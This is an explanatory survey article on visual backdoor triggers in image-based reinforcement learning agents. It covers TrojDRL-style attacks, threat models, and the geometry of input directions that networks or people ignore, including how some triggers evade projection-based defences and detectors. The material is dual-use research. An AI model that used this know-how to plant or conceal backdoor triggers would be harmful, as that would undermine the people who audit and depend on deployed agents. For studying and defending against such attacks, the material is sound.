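# Hidden visual triggers in image-based agents: low-sensitivity input directions and detectability

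## What is a visual backdoor in an agent, and when is its trigger hidden?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears in the model's input. In a visual backdoor, the trigger is a change to an image, such as a sticker on a road sign, a small square in the corner of a screen or a faint texture over the whole picture. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where a backdoor causes a wrong label. An agent acts repeatedly on what its camera or screen shows, so a backdoor can cause a wrong action that also affects what happens next.

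An attacker who wants a backdoor to last has a reason to hide its trigger. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a recent attack, SpecDRL, that places triggers in the "least sensitive subspaces" of the agent's input, where the response to them is weakest, to exploit "perceptual blind spots". A network may respond very little to a change in an image that a person would notice. Neither a weak network response nor a person's failure to notice the trigger settles whether a program that checks the agent would find it.

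### From image to action

An image-based agent works in a loop. At each step it receives an observation, usually the last few frames, so that motion is visible. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses Breakout, an Atari video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, in its experiments. In its version of the game, each observation is a stack of four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. A neural network, called the policy, turns those numbers into a probability for each available action (move left, move right or stay put). The agent uses these probabilities to choose an action, the game advances, and the agent receives the next observation. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error, making actions more probable when they lead to more reward. Agents built on vision-language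 models, which process images and text together, use a much larger network in the same role.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, give a compact definition of a backdoored policy. Write *x* for a clean observation, *f*(*x*) for the same observation with the trigger in it, and π(· | *x*) for the action probabilities that a policy produces on *x*. Then

π_backdoored(· | *x*) ≈ π_clean(· | *x*), and π_backdoored(· | *f*(*x*)) ≈ π_target(· | *f*(*x*)),

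where π_target is whatever behaviour the attacker wants. On clean images the two policies act alike, so ordinary test scores give no warning. On triggered images they part. The first "≈" leaves room for small differences even when no trigger is present, and some detectors look for exactly those.

The standard example is *TrojDRL*, in which Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues planted backdoors in agents that play five Atari games. Their trigger is a grey square, three pixels by three (some later papers describe it as white), in the top left corner of the screen, where nothing relevant to the game happens. By their criteria, an attack succeeds if the backdoored agent scores about as well as a normally trained one when the square is absent and badly when it is present, while the normally trained agent scores about the same either way.

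When the attacker wanted a particular action, the backdoored agents chose it 99 to 100 percent of the time with the square on screen. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. In Breakout, the backdoored agents lost a life after an average of 24 to 32 triggered observations, depending on the version of the attack, compared with 822 for a normal agent. About 20 observations pass between hits of the ball, so the backdoored agents were missing roughly the next ball. The harm was less uniform than one would expect from the success rate. In Crazy Climber, the backdoored agents survived for an average of 423 to 483 observations and the normal one for 664, but the standard deviations were 384 to 480, so survival time separates them only weakly. The damage is much clearer in the score, since the normal agent gained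 13,870 points before it failed and the backdoored ones gained none.

An action that looks good at the time can also harm an agent. Bharti and colleagues construct a toy world in which the best course is to forgo a reward of 1 now and collect a steady income later. If the agent discounts each future step by a factor of 0.99, that income is worth 99. If the trigger appears even once, the agent takes the immediate reward and permanently loses access to the income. The trigger changes only what the agent perceives, and the world still responds as usual to the action the agent takes.

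### Backdoor triggers and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is also a change to an image that makes a network go wrong, but it works on a network that nobody has tampered with. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of stray road markings that could steer a driverless car into oncoming traffic. Its taxonomy of attacks calls this evasion and, as the OECD summarises it, lists poisoning as a separate category. To make an adversarial example, the attacker searches for a change that the finished network already responds to, whereas with a backdoor the attacker picks the change and gets the network to respond to it.

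Untampered agents are quite easy to fool in the first way. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) reports that very small perturbations mislead an agent that plays Pong from pixels. In *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019), changing at most four pixels fooled most of the Atari policies tested. Yet the grey square covers nine pixels, and normally trained agents play on as if it were absent. The effect therefore depends far more on which pixels change, and how they change, than on how many.

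This is why Kiourti and colleagues' third condition matters. If a normal agent also collapsed when the square appeared, the experiment would have found a weakness that existed without the tampering. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since some attacks need both a tampered model and a specially computed perturbation (see the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

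### Who plants a backdoor, and what a defender holds

A threat model states what the attacker can alter and what the defender can inspect. Results in this field mean little without one.

The most obvious attacker is a supplier. Training a good policy is expensive, so Bharti and colleagues consider a user who downloads one from a party they have no particular reason to trust. Kiourti and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. A strong attacker runs the training, as a cloud provider might, and can interfere with the agent's actions, observations and rewards. A weak attacker can reach only the observations and rewards, perhaps by breaking into the simulator. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, add the malicious employee. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) demonstrates that an attacker can also introduce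 a backdoor at points in the supply chain other than training. In each case, someone must still put the trigger in front of the agent once it is in use. In the Atari experiments, this means changing the screen image directly. It would be harder on a road, where someone would have to put up a sticker that the camera can pick up from the right distance.

Defenders usually have less to work with. Bharti and colleagues give the defender the suspect policy and a supply of clean runs, but not the resources to retrain the policy. They compare this defender to a car owner who test-drives untrusted driving software for a few days in an enclosed facility. The defender in *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which concerns controllers for mobile networks rather than images, also has clean runs but cannot look inside the policy. Vyas and colleagues allow access to the network's weights, so their defender can record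 its internal activity. Yu and colleagues assume a defender who has only the finished policy, but their detector takes its baseline from clean runs, so this defender also needs a trigger-free period. All four defences assume that somebody can vouch for such a period. Access to the training data would also help, but a supplier who planted the backdoor is unlikely to hand it over.

### Hidden from whom?

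A trigger may be hidden from a person who looks at the image, an untampered network that receives it, or an automated detector. Hiding it from one of these doesn't necessarily hide it from the others.

A trigger's perceptual stealth is how hard it is for a person to notice. A trigger can also be hidden in the sense that it doesn't change the untampered network's output. This has to be measured on the network before tampering, because the backdoored network responds strongly to the trigger by design. Detectability is how reliably a given method, with stated access and a stated false-alarm rate, finds the trigger or the backdoor. The definition includes the false-alarm rate because a program that flagged every image would catch every trigger but be useless.

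The grey square shows how the three differ. Anyone who looks at the corner of the screen can see it, but it hardly changes how a normal agent plays. To test detection, Kiourti and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, a method that searches for a small image change capable of pushing a model towards one particular output. On the Breakout agent whose trigger called up a fixed action, the search recovered something close to the square. On an agent whose trigger made it act more or less at random, the search failed because there was no single output to find. The square was the same in both cases and only the behaviour the attacker had attached to it differed, so detectability cannot depend on the picture alone. The reverse mismatch also occurs. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on image classifiers that barely disturb the image often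 leave clear traces inside the model.

The word "stealth" can also mislead, because it doesn't always mean that the trigger is hard to see. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea) defines attack stealth as the poisoned agent performing as well as a normal one when no trigger is present, and leaves detection at test time out of scope. The definition is reasonable, but an attack that meets it can use a large, obvious trigger.

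### A picture with two pixels

A camera with only two pixels can illustrate the geometry behind the phrase "low-sensitivity direction". Each image can be plotted as a point, with the left pixel's brightness on the horizontal axis and the right pixel's on the vertical axis. If the two pixels always match in normal surroundings, the camera records images such as (10, 10), (20, 20) and (30, 30), which lie on a diagonal line.

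A change to an image is an arrow, or vector, on this sheet. Brightening the left pixel by 4 and darkening the right by 4 is the arrow (4, −4), which an attacker can add to any image. An input direction is an arrow without a fixed length, a pattern of pixel changes that an attacker can apply faintly or strongly. The diagonal line is a subspace, the set of all points reachable from zero by combining moves along one or more chosen directions.

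The variance along a direction is the average squared distance of the images from their mean, measured along that direction. For the three images above, the variance is about 133 along the diagonal and zero across it. Projection onto the diagonal moves an image to the nearest point on that line, which here means replacing both pixels with their average. The arrow (4, −4) turns the image (20, 20) into (24, 16), and projection turns it back into (20, 20), which removes the change. The arrow (4, 4) turns (20, 20) into (24, 24), which projection leaves unchanged because it is already on the diagonal. If the attacker brightens only the left pixel by 4, the image becomes (24, 20) and its projection is (22, 22), so part of the change survives.

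A Breakout observation needs 28,224 axes instead of two, but the operations are the same. Bharti and colleagues define the safe subspace as the span of the directions in which clean observations vary most. Its complement consists of all the directions at right angles to it, along which clean observations hardly vary. In one of their examples, an agent plays a version of the game Boxing by reading the console's memory instead of the screen. One byte of that memory is always zero in clean play, so the direction that raises that byte has no variance and lies in the complement.

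### Three senses of low sensitivity

"Low sensitivity" can thus mean low variance in normal images. This variance depends on the environment and how the agent usually behaves there, and one can measure it without looking inside the network.

A direction has low gain when the network's output changes little per unit of change in the image along it. For a direction *u* of length 1 and a small strength ε, gain is the size of π(· | *x* + ε*u*) − π(· | *x*), divided by ε. It can differ from one image *x* to the next. Low visibility means that people have trouble seeing the change, so it has to be measured with human observers.

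The two-pixel camera shows that a policy's gain can be zero or high in a direction where normal images have no variance. A policy that brakes when the total brightness is high has zero gain across the diagonal, because the arrow (4, −4) leaves the total unchanged. A policy that steers towards the brighter pixel responds only to the difference between the pixels, so its gain is greatest across the diagonal. Tests on normal images alone would not reveal this, because those images never vary in that direction.

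Real triggers can also be hidden in one sense but not another. The small perturbations that fool a Pong agent are hard to see but have a large effect on the agent. The grey square is easy to see but has little effect on a normal agent. When Bharti and colleagues put a somewhat larger square in the same corner of Breakout, projection onto the safe subspace removed it, as expected for a change in a direction with little variance. Vyas and colleagues used a single missing brick in the Breakout wall as their trigger. A player can see the gap but has little reason to find it odd, since bricks disappear all the time in Breakout, even though the rules make this particular gap nearly impossible. Projection did not remove this trigger because it lay within the safe subspace, and the backdoored agent kept responding to it.

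## How are the image directions that a network ignores found?

A network ignores an image direction if changing the image along that direction changes the output little or not at all. For a single linear layer, linear algebra gives all of these directions exactly. Methods for a whole network are approximate, and it matters how well the directions they find hold up for other images and larger changes.

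### Exact answers for a linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of fixed weights, *A*. The null space of *A* is the set of all changes δ for which *A*δ = 0. Since *A*(*x* + δ) = *Ax* + *A*δ, adding such a change to any input leaves the layer's output unchanged, however large the change is.

In a small example, a camera has three pixels and a layer computes two numbers from them, the sum of the first two pixels and the value of the third. The layer's matrix *A* has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The change (4, −4, 0) raises the first pixel by as much as it lowers the second, so neither output changes. Every other ignored change is a multiple of this one, so the null space has one dimension. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the dimension of the null space as *n* − rank(*A*), where *n* is the number of inputs and the rank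 is the number of linearly independent outputs. Here that is 3 − 2 = 1. If the second output were twice the first, the rank would drop to 1 and the null space would have two dimensions.

A linear layer that takes in more numbers than it puts out must ignore some directions in its input. Vision transformers, a common kind of image network, often begin with such a layer. They cut the image into square patches, and a linear "patch-embedding" layer turns each patch into a list of numbers. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours contains 768 numbers. The smallest model in the table below reduces them to 192, which leaves 576 ignored dimensions in every patch. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, computed the null spaces of several ready-made models.

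| Model | Patch size in pixels | Numbers in | Numbers out | Null-space dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-tiny | 16 × 16 | 768 | 192 | 576 |
| ViT-small | 16 × 16 | 768 | 384 | 384 |
| ViT-small | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 384 | 2,688 |
| ViT-base | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 |
| ViT-base | 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | 2 |
| ViT-large | 16 × 16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 |

ViT-base with 16-pixel patches has 2 ignored directions by measurement, whereas subtraction alone would predict zero, so two of its 768 outputs are redundant. In ViT-tiny, three quarters of all image dimensions have no effect on the network's computation, because later layers receive only the first layer's output.

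The same counting argument applies to agents. The first layer of the standard Atari network turns the 28,224 numbers of an observation into 12,800, so its null space has at least 15,424 dimensions, more than half of the input's dimensions.

The strength of an ignored change is limited because pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness. A change that pushes pixels past either limit gets cut off, and what remains is usually no longer in the null space. When Chen and colleagues built very large ignored changes, they had to add a penalty that kept the pixels within range.

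Even a layer with no null space has a direction that affects its output least, the eigenvector of *A*ᵀ*A* with the smallest eigenvalue. (An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor.) Chen and colleagues compared null-space changes and changes along this least harmful direction with random noise and adversarial perturbations on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. At the lowest strength, null-space changes moved the outputs by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. The least harmful direction moved them by 0.0003, random noise by 0.12 and the adversarial perturbation by 6.2. At 32 times that strength, null-space changes still moved the outputs by less than 10⁻¹⁴, while the least harmful direction moved them by 0.01 and random noise by 5.0. Weak random noise can look almost as harmless as a specially computed direction, and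 the difference shows only at higher strengths.

Later layers of a network ignore further changes, but many of these are ignored only for certain images. A ReLU, the most common non-linear step, replaces every negative number with zero, so adding 2 to an input of −3 has no effect on its output, while adding 2 to an input of 2 does. Only the first layer's null space applies to every image without further checks.

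The directions that one network ignores usually do affect other networks. When Chen and colleagues added changes that were harmless to one model to the inputs of another, the second model's outputs shifted considerably. They propose using this difference as a fingerprint to identify models. It also means that an attacker can't reliably use one network's weights to find the directions another ignores.

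### Gains at a single image

To treat the network as a whole, one can replace it near a given image with a linear approximation. The Jacobian, *J*, is the matrix of output changes per pixel change, with one row for each output and one column for each pixel. For a small change δ,

*f*(*x* + δ) ≈ *f*(*x*) + *J*(*x*)δ.

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) uses this approximation to measure how sensitive an agent's image encoder is. The derivation drops all terms of second and higher order, assuming δ is small. The paper then takes the Frobenius norm of *J*, a single number that measures overall sensitivity but doesn't show which directions the encoder ignores.

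Singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular input directions, called the right singular vectors, and a gain for each, called its singular value. The ignored directions are those with the smallest singular values.

Suppose a network takes the two-pixel camera's image and computes a braking score, equal to the left pixel plus the right pixel, and a steering score, equal to 0.1 times the left pixel minus 0.1 times the right. Its Jacobian has the rows (1, 1) and (0.1, −0.1). One singular vector lies along the diagonal and has a gain of 1.41. The other is perpendicular to it and has a gain of 0.14. The arrows (4, 4) and (4, −4) both have a length of 5.66, but the first moves the outputs by 8 and the second by only 0.8. Neither gain is zero, but a change perpendicular to the diagonal can be ten times as large as one along it and have the same effect.

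An image-based policy takes in far more pixels than it has actions. Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* that a policy with *n* inputs and *m* outputs has a Jacobian whose null space has at least *n* − *m* dimensions at every state. In a version of Breakout with three actions, the action probabilities must add up to 1, so only two can vary freely. At least 28,222 of the 28,224 input dimensions therefore have zero gain at any single observation. A random direction has, on average, less than 1 percent of its length in the remaining two dimensions. Zero gain at one image is therefore normal and doesn't indicate a special weakness.

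The number of directions that matter in practice can be even smaller than the number of outputs. *Mind the Phase* (2026), a study of walking robots, measures this number with the Jacobian's effective rank, a count that gives little weight to directions with small gains. When the effective rank is low, the robot's actions depend mainly on a few directions in its observations.

The computation time depends mostly on the number of outputs. *Conditioning of Reinforcement Learning Agents and its Policy Regularization Application* (2019) describes a full singular value decomposition as time-consuming. Standard software computes one row of *J* per backward pass through the network, so the time is manageable for a handful of actions but becomes a real obstacle when the outputs are thousands of internal features.

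### Fisher information

The Fisher information matrix, *F*, measures how well an ideal observer could tell from a network's noisy outputs that the image had changed. In *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) define the sensitivity to a small change *u* as the square root of *u*ᵀ*Fu*. If every output carries independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, then *F* = *J*ᵀ*J*, where *J* is the network's Jacobian. The eigenvectors of *F* are then the right singular vectors of *J*, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values, so *F* adds nothing to the Jacobian. *F* is useful when some outputs are noisier than others, because it gives less weight to shifts in the noisier ones.

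Policies that choose actions at random already have noise. Christie and colleagues build *F* from the gradients of the logarithm of each action's probability, so ½*u*ᵀ*Fu* approximates the divergence between the action probabilities before and after the input changes by *u*. This differs slightly from gain measured on the probabilities themselves, because a given small rise in probability counts 500 times as much for an action with probability 0.001 as for one with probability 0.5. A direction that makes a very rare action slightly less rare can therefore have low gain but still produce a noticeable value of ½*u*ᵀ*Fu*.

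The obstacle is the size of *F*, which has nearly 800 million entries (28,224 × 28,224) for an Atari observation and more than 22 billion for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) uses a method called power iteration, which only needs the product of *F* and a given image. Software can compute that product without storing *F*. The method starts with random noise, multiplies it by *F*, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the most sensitive direction more than the others, until only that direction is left.

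To find the least sensitive direction, they subtract the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal of *F* and run the procedure again. The subtraction makes the direction with the lowest gain the one that the matrix stretches most. In the two-pixel example, *F* has the rows (1.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.01), with eigenvalues 2 and 0.02. Starting from (1, 0), one multiplication by *F* gives (1.01, 0.99), which is almost parallel to (1, 1). After the subtraction, the rows are (−0.99, 0.99) and (0.99, −0.99), and one multiplication from the same start gives (−0.99, 0.99), which is perpendicular to (1, 1).

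In a real network, thousands of eigenvalues may lie close to zero. The second run then has no single direction to converge to, so it returns a mixture that depends on the initial noise. The mixture is still a valid low-gain direction, but it is only one of many.

Berardino and colleagues developed the method to compare networks with human vision. Feather and colleagues extended it to compare several networks on the same image, by searching for a pair of changes on which the networks' relative sensitivities differ most. Random changes barely distinguished four simple models of early vision, but the computed pair distinguished them clearly. Networks can therefore respond similarly to random changes but differ in which specific changes they ignore.

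### From one image to many

A trigger usually has to work at many moments, so an attacker would want a direction that the untampered policy ignores at all of them. But the policy's null space can differ from image to image. Suppose the images have only two pixels, and the policy responds only to the left pixel at one image and only to the right pixel at another. Every direction then affects the policy's output for at least one of the two images.

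To handle this, Christie and colleagues average the sensitivity matrices over many states. No matrix can contribute a negative amount, so a direction has zero sensitivity in the average only if it has zero sensitivity at every state included. For the two images just described, the average has eigenvalues ½ and ½, so no direction is ignored at both images. The smallest eigenvalues of the average therefore measure how far the states are from ignoring the same directions.

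To make robots more reliable, they trained policies to ignore the same irrelevant changes at related states. On a real robot arm, the average success rate over three tasks rose from 18 to 57 percent. Ordinary training had evidently left the policies quite inconsistent in which changes they ignored. These policies received lists of measured positions, not images, so the size of the effect may be different with cameras.

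With images, using too few samples can also make sensitive directions look ignored. Each Breakout observation can reveal at most two sensitive directions, so an average over 1,000 observations has a rank of at most 2,000. At least 26,224 dimensions will then appear to be ignored, even if the network is sensitive to some of them on the next thousand observations. Candidate directions therefore need to be tested on images that weren't used to find them.

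Liu and colleagues ran such a test on vision transformers. Beyond the exact null space of the first layer, they looked for changes that barely affect the output of the rest of the network. They used gradient descent to adjust a noise pattern so that it changed the model's outputs as little as possible on about 9,500 photographs, with an extra term that kept the pattern from shrinking to nothing. The resulting patterns also had little effect on the predictions for about 4,000 other photographs. Shuffling a pattern's entries, which preserves its size but changes its direction, made the predictions much worse.

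Liu and colleagues added the noise after the patch-embedding layer, so these patterns are changes to the patch embeddings, not to pixels. The patterns behave somewhat like a null space, in that weakening one or blending two kept the effect small, but Liu and colleagues claim this only for a limited range of strengths.

### Why a local estimate can fail

The Jacobian gives a function's slope at one point, and the slope may be different elsewhere. For example, suppose a ReLU unit outputs max(0, left − right − 5), where left and right are pixel values. At the image (20, 20), its gain is zero in every direction. Adding the arrow (2, −2) leaves the output at zero, as the Jacobian predicts. Adding (8, −8) makes the difference between the pixels 16 and raises the output to 11, although the Jacobian predicts no change.

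Action probabilities can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a policy gives one of two actions a probability of 0.9999. At that point, the probability falls by only about 0.0001 per unit decrease in the action's score. A straight-line estimate from that rate gives a probability of 0.9989 after a ten-unit decrease, but the true probability is 0.31. A very confident policy can therefore look insensitive to almost everything, so it is safer to measure gains on the scores from which the network computes the probabilities.

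One can change an image a great deal without changing the network's output much by recalculating the gradient at each step. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) start from a source image, such as a goose, and move towards a target image of another class, such as a terrier. At each step they remove the part of the move that would alter the classifier's confidence in "goose", and add a small correction for any confidence lost to curvature. The final image looks like the terrier, but the classifier is still confident that it is a goose.

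They ran this on about 1,000 source images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with five targets for each. For a normally trained ResNet-50, the final images were nearly indistinguishable from their targets, with a structural similarity of 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. The network's confidence in the source class averaged 0.96 along the straight line from the source image to the final image, compared with 0.99 at the source image.

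The straight line is surprising because the search can follow a curve. It means the classifier ignores a single input direction over a very large range. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest this happens because a ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of the *n*-dimensional image space. When a line crosses *k* regions, there are still typically *n* − *k* dimensions that the network ignores in all of them. Since *n* is in the tens of thousands or more, many such dimensions can remain even when the line crosses many regions.

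Each such direction belongs to one source image, and confidence collapses soon after the line passes its end point, so it is much more limited than a direction in a null space. The directions also don't combine freely. Over triangles formed by a source image and two of its final images, the normal ResNet-50's average confidence was only 0.56, compared with 0.83 for a version with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes designed to fool it. The training had made the network less sensitive across whole regions far outside the range of changes it was meant to resist.

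The methods differ in what they require and in what they can establish:

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Where the result holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null space of the first layer (Chen and colleagues; Liu and colleagues) | First-layer weights | One matrix decomposition | Every image, at any strength the pixels allow |
| Jacobian singular vectors | The network's gradients | One backward pass per output, plus a decomposition | One image, small changes |
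| Fisher information by power iteration (Berardino and colleagues) | The network's gradients | Repeated multiplications until the direction settles | One image, small changes |
| Averaged sensitivity matrix (Christie and colleagues) | Gradients and a sample of states | A Jacobian for every state | The sampled states, small changes |
| Learned noise patterns (Liu and colleagues) | Gradients and a set of images | Optimisation over the whole set | On average over similar images, at limited strengths |
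| Constant-confidence paths (Balasubramanian and colleagues) | Gradients, a source image and a target image | A new gradient at every step | One source image, as far as the end of the path |

### Measurements on reinforcement learning policies

Research on game-playing policies has mostly examined directions with unusually high sensitivity rather than those the network ignores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) defines a direction as highly sensitive if a small change along it sharply reduces the agent's total reward, while a random change of the same size does not. The definition uses reward because games do not specify a correct action for each frame, and a different action is not necessarily worse.

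Korkmaz computed a direction from one randomly chosen frame and added it to every frame of a separate game. Korkmaz measured the impact on a scale from 0, where the agent scored as usual, to 1, where it did as badly as if it had always chosen the worst action. With the more consistent of two methods for computing the direction, the impact ranged from 0.52 in TimePilot to 1.0 in Pong. Random noise of equal size had an impact of only 0.03 to 0.08 in the same six games, partly because Korkmaz chose a size at which noise would do little. The contrast still fits the geometry, since a random direction lies almost entirely among directions with little or no gain.

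The sensitive directions also transferred between policies. Directions computed in one game had impacts of 0.31 to 0.99 in others, and directions from an ordinary Pong policy completely disabled an adversarially trained one. Korkmaz attributes this transfer to game features that different policies all learn to use. Chen and colleagues found the opposite for harmless changes, which failed to transfer between classifiers. There need not be a similar common cause for what networks leave unused, but the two sets of experiments are too different for a firm comparison.

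Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asks how stable these directions are. The method averages products of gradients over the frames an agent visits, much as Christie and colleagues do for their matrix, and takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Korkmaz then takes the direction found on one set of frames and measures its sensitivity on another set, as a share of the maximum there. Between two ordinary runs of the same policy, the share was 0.99 in Freeway, 0.84 in BankHeist and 0.49 in Pong. When the second run used slightly blurred frames, the shares fell to 0.27, 0.10 and 0.08. A sensitivity map made under one set of viewing conditions may therefore be unreliable under another. In adversarially trained policies, the most sensitive areas were in different parts of the screen. These findings are consistent with the earlier transfer results,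 since a direction can do damage without being the most sensitive one.

Changes that a network is sensitive to can sometimes be found without access to the network. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) applied simple alterations such as shifting the screen by a pixel or two, rotating it by a few degrees or blurring it. In five games these had impacts of about 0.6 to 1.0, similar to those of computed perturbations. Most of these alterations are not strictly input directions, because the pixel changes they make depend on the picture.

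Uniform brightening is an exception, since it adds the same amount to every pixel. In one comparison, Korkmaz raised the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 units. The ordinary policy's score hardly changed, so it tolerated a fairly wide range of strengths along this direction, but the adversarially trained policy collapsed within that range. Ordinary policies failed in BankHeist and Pong when brightening by 40 units was combined with higher contrast.

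## Do people overlook the same changes that networks ignore?

Networks ignore some of the changes that people overlook, but not all of them. Researchers can calculate which image directions a network ignores, but to find the ones that people overlook, they have to show people pictures and count their mistakes. Vision scientists have done this for decades, mostly with simple patterns, and their results explain fairly well which faint changes a viewer will miss.

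### How researchers measure visibility

In a typical experiment, a viewer sees two images in random order, one of them altered, and has to pick the altered one. Someone who can't see the difference will be right half the time. The experimenter varies the strength of the change to find the detection threshold, the strength at which the viewer is right on, say, 75 percent of trials. Sensitivity is 1 divided by this threshold. If the original image already contains a pattern and the experimenter makes it stronger, the smallest increase that people reliably see is the just-noticeable difference. Both measurements apply to one kind of change on one background.

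The contrast sensitivity function gives a viewer's sensitivity to contrast in the simplest case, usually a striped pattern on a plain background, for each width of stripe. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) fitted a single function to data from 18 studies. It also accounts for flicker, colour, brightness, the size of the pattern and its distance from where the viewer is looking.

Vision scientists measure how fine stripes are in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs in one degree of the visual field. A degree covers about 60 pixels on a modern monitor at a normal distance. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) puts peak human sensitivity at 2 to 4 cycles per degree, which means stripes roughly 8 to 15 pixels wide. The eye's optics blur finer stripes. Interactions between neighbouring nerve cells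 weaken the response to coarser ones, which helps people ignore gradual changes in lighting.

People are very sensitive near the peak. An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels per colour, and Cai and colleagues note that the steps between levels are often larger than human thresholds. Even the smallest change such an image can hold may therefore be visible if it forms the right pattern on a plain background.

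Texture makes changes harder to see. This effect, called masking, is strongest when the texture and the change have similar stripe widths and orientations. In *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*, viewers needed more contrast to detect a target against a 40 percent contrast mask than against a 15 percent one. For natural backgrounds, *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* (Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler, 2023) cites earlier work showing that the detection threshold is proportional to the background's brightness times its contrast times its similarity to the target. By that rule, doubling only the contrast lets a background hide a change twice as strong. *The visibility of Eidolon distortions in things and stuff* also reports that viewers found distortions harder to detect in heavily textured colour images.

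Visibility may also depend on how much natural images vary. *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures* tests whether people are least sensitive to the kinds of texture change that are rarest in nature. With a single scaling factor, measurements of natural images predicted viewers' thresholds. This relationship doesn't hold for every kind of change. If it did, triggers in the complement of the safe subspace would be hard to see, but one such trigger, a grey square in the corner of an Atari screen, is easy to see.

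### The same patterns shown to networks

Cai and colleagues ran nine such tests on 45 image networks. They measured how different two images were to a network by calculating the angle between the network's internal features for each image.

None of the networks followed the human curve for faint patterns on plain backgrounds. They were generally less sensitive than people at low contrast, and some responded erratically as the stripes became finer. Agreement was better for masking, where DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly matched the slopes of the human data. Cai and colleagues suggest that training teaches networks more about masking because natural photographs contain many overlapping textures but few barely visible patterns on blank backgrounds. People and networks may therefore both miss a change in a busy image, but a person could see a faint pattern on a blank wall that barely affects the network.

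### The eigen-distortion experiment

A network and a person may differ most on changes other than convenient ones such as stripes and noise. Berardino and colleagues used their Fisher-information method to compute, for each model and photograph, the changes to which the model is most and least sensitive, which they call eigen-distortions. If the model resembles human vision, people should notice the most-sensitive change when it is very weak and the least-sensitive change only when it is strong.

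Viewers saw one of six photographs and an altered copy of it for one second each, in random order, with a blank screen in between. They then said which looked more distorted. Each viewer did this 120 times per distortion, at varying strengths. The threshold was the strength at which they were right 75 percent of the time.

A model's score was the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two thresholds, averaged over photographs and viewers. If people need ten times as much of the "least noticeable" change as of the "most noticeable" one, the score is 2.3. A score of 0 means that people see both equally easily, so the model failed to predict a difference in visibility. Berardino and colleagues also included a baseline that treats every direction as equally visible and uses random noise as its distortion.

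The first round had ten viewers and tested six stages of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects. The early stages predicted human vision moderately well and the later ones less well. At deeper stages, the changes the network was most sensitive to became easier for people to see, as they should, but the changes it was least sensitive to generally became easier to see too. Berardino and colleagues suggest that training may have made the network insensitive to things that people notice, or that the architecture may force this, since the deepest stage has fewer outputs than the image has pixels.

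The second round had 19 viewers and tested three models fitted to people's ratings of distorted photographs: a generic four-layer network with 436,908 parameters, a weighted combination of VGG16's layers, and a model with only 12 parameters that imitates the first stages of the visual pathway. The 12-parameter model filters the image and then divides each response by the brightness and contrast of its surroundings. This division, called local normalisation, weakens the response to a faint change amid strong texture, much as masking does.

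The three models predicted held-out ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82. But the 12-parameter model predicted people's thresholds for the eigen-distortions far better than the other two, which did somewhat worse than the early stages of the original VGG16. Berardino and colleagues also tested three simplified versions of the 12-parameter model. Versions that kept more of its components predicted thresholds better, and every version with local normalisation did better than every stage of VGG16.

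The evidence comes from only six photographs, but it strongly suggests that a model can agree with people about common distortions, such as blur and compression, and still be wrong about unusual ones. This matters for hidden triggers because an attacker can choose an unusual distortion.

### Principal distortions

Berardino and colleagues' method needs two distortions for every model, so comparing many models takes a lot of viewers' time. Feather and colleagues need only one pair for the whole set of models. They choose the two distortions that best tell the models apart and call them principal distortions.

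Feather and colleagues tried the method on the 12-parameter model and its three simplified versions. For each model, they rescaled the pair of changes until the model was equally sensitive to both. If the model matched human vision, the two changes should then look equally strong. Judging by eye themselves, the researchers could see both changes when the pair was scaled for the full model or the simplest version. For each of the two intermediate versions, one change was obvious and the other was invisible or nearly so.

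The simplest version's good result is odd, because it did worst of the four in Berardino and colleagues' measurements. A model might happen to be right about one pair of changes and wrong about others. Feather and colleagues ran no experiment with viewers, so the measured thresholds deserve more weight.

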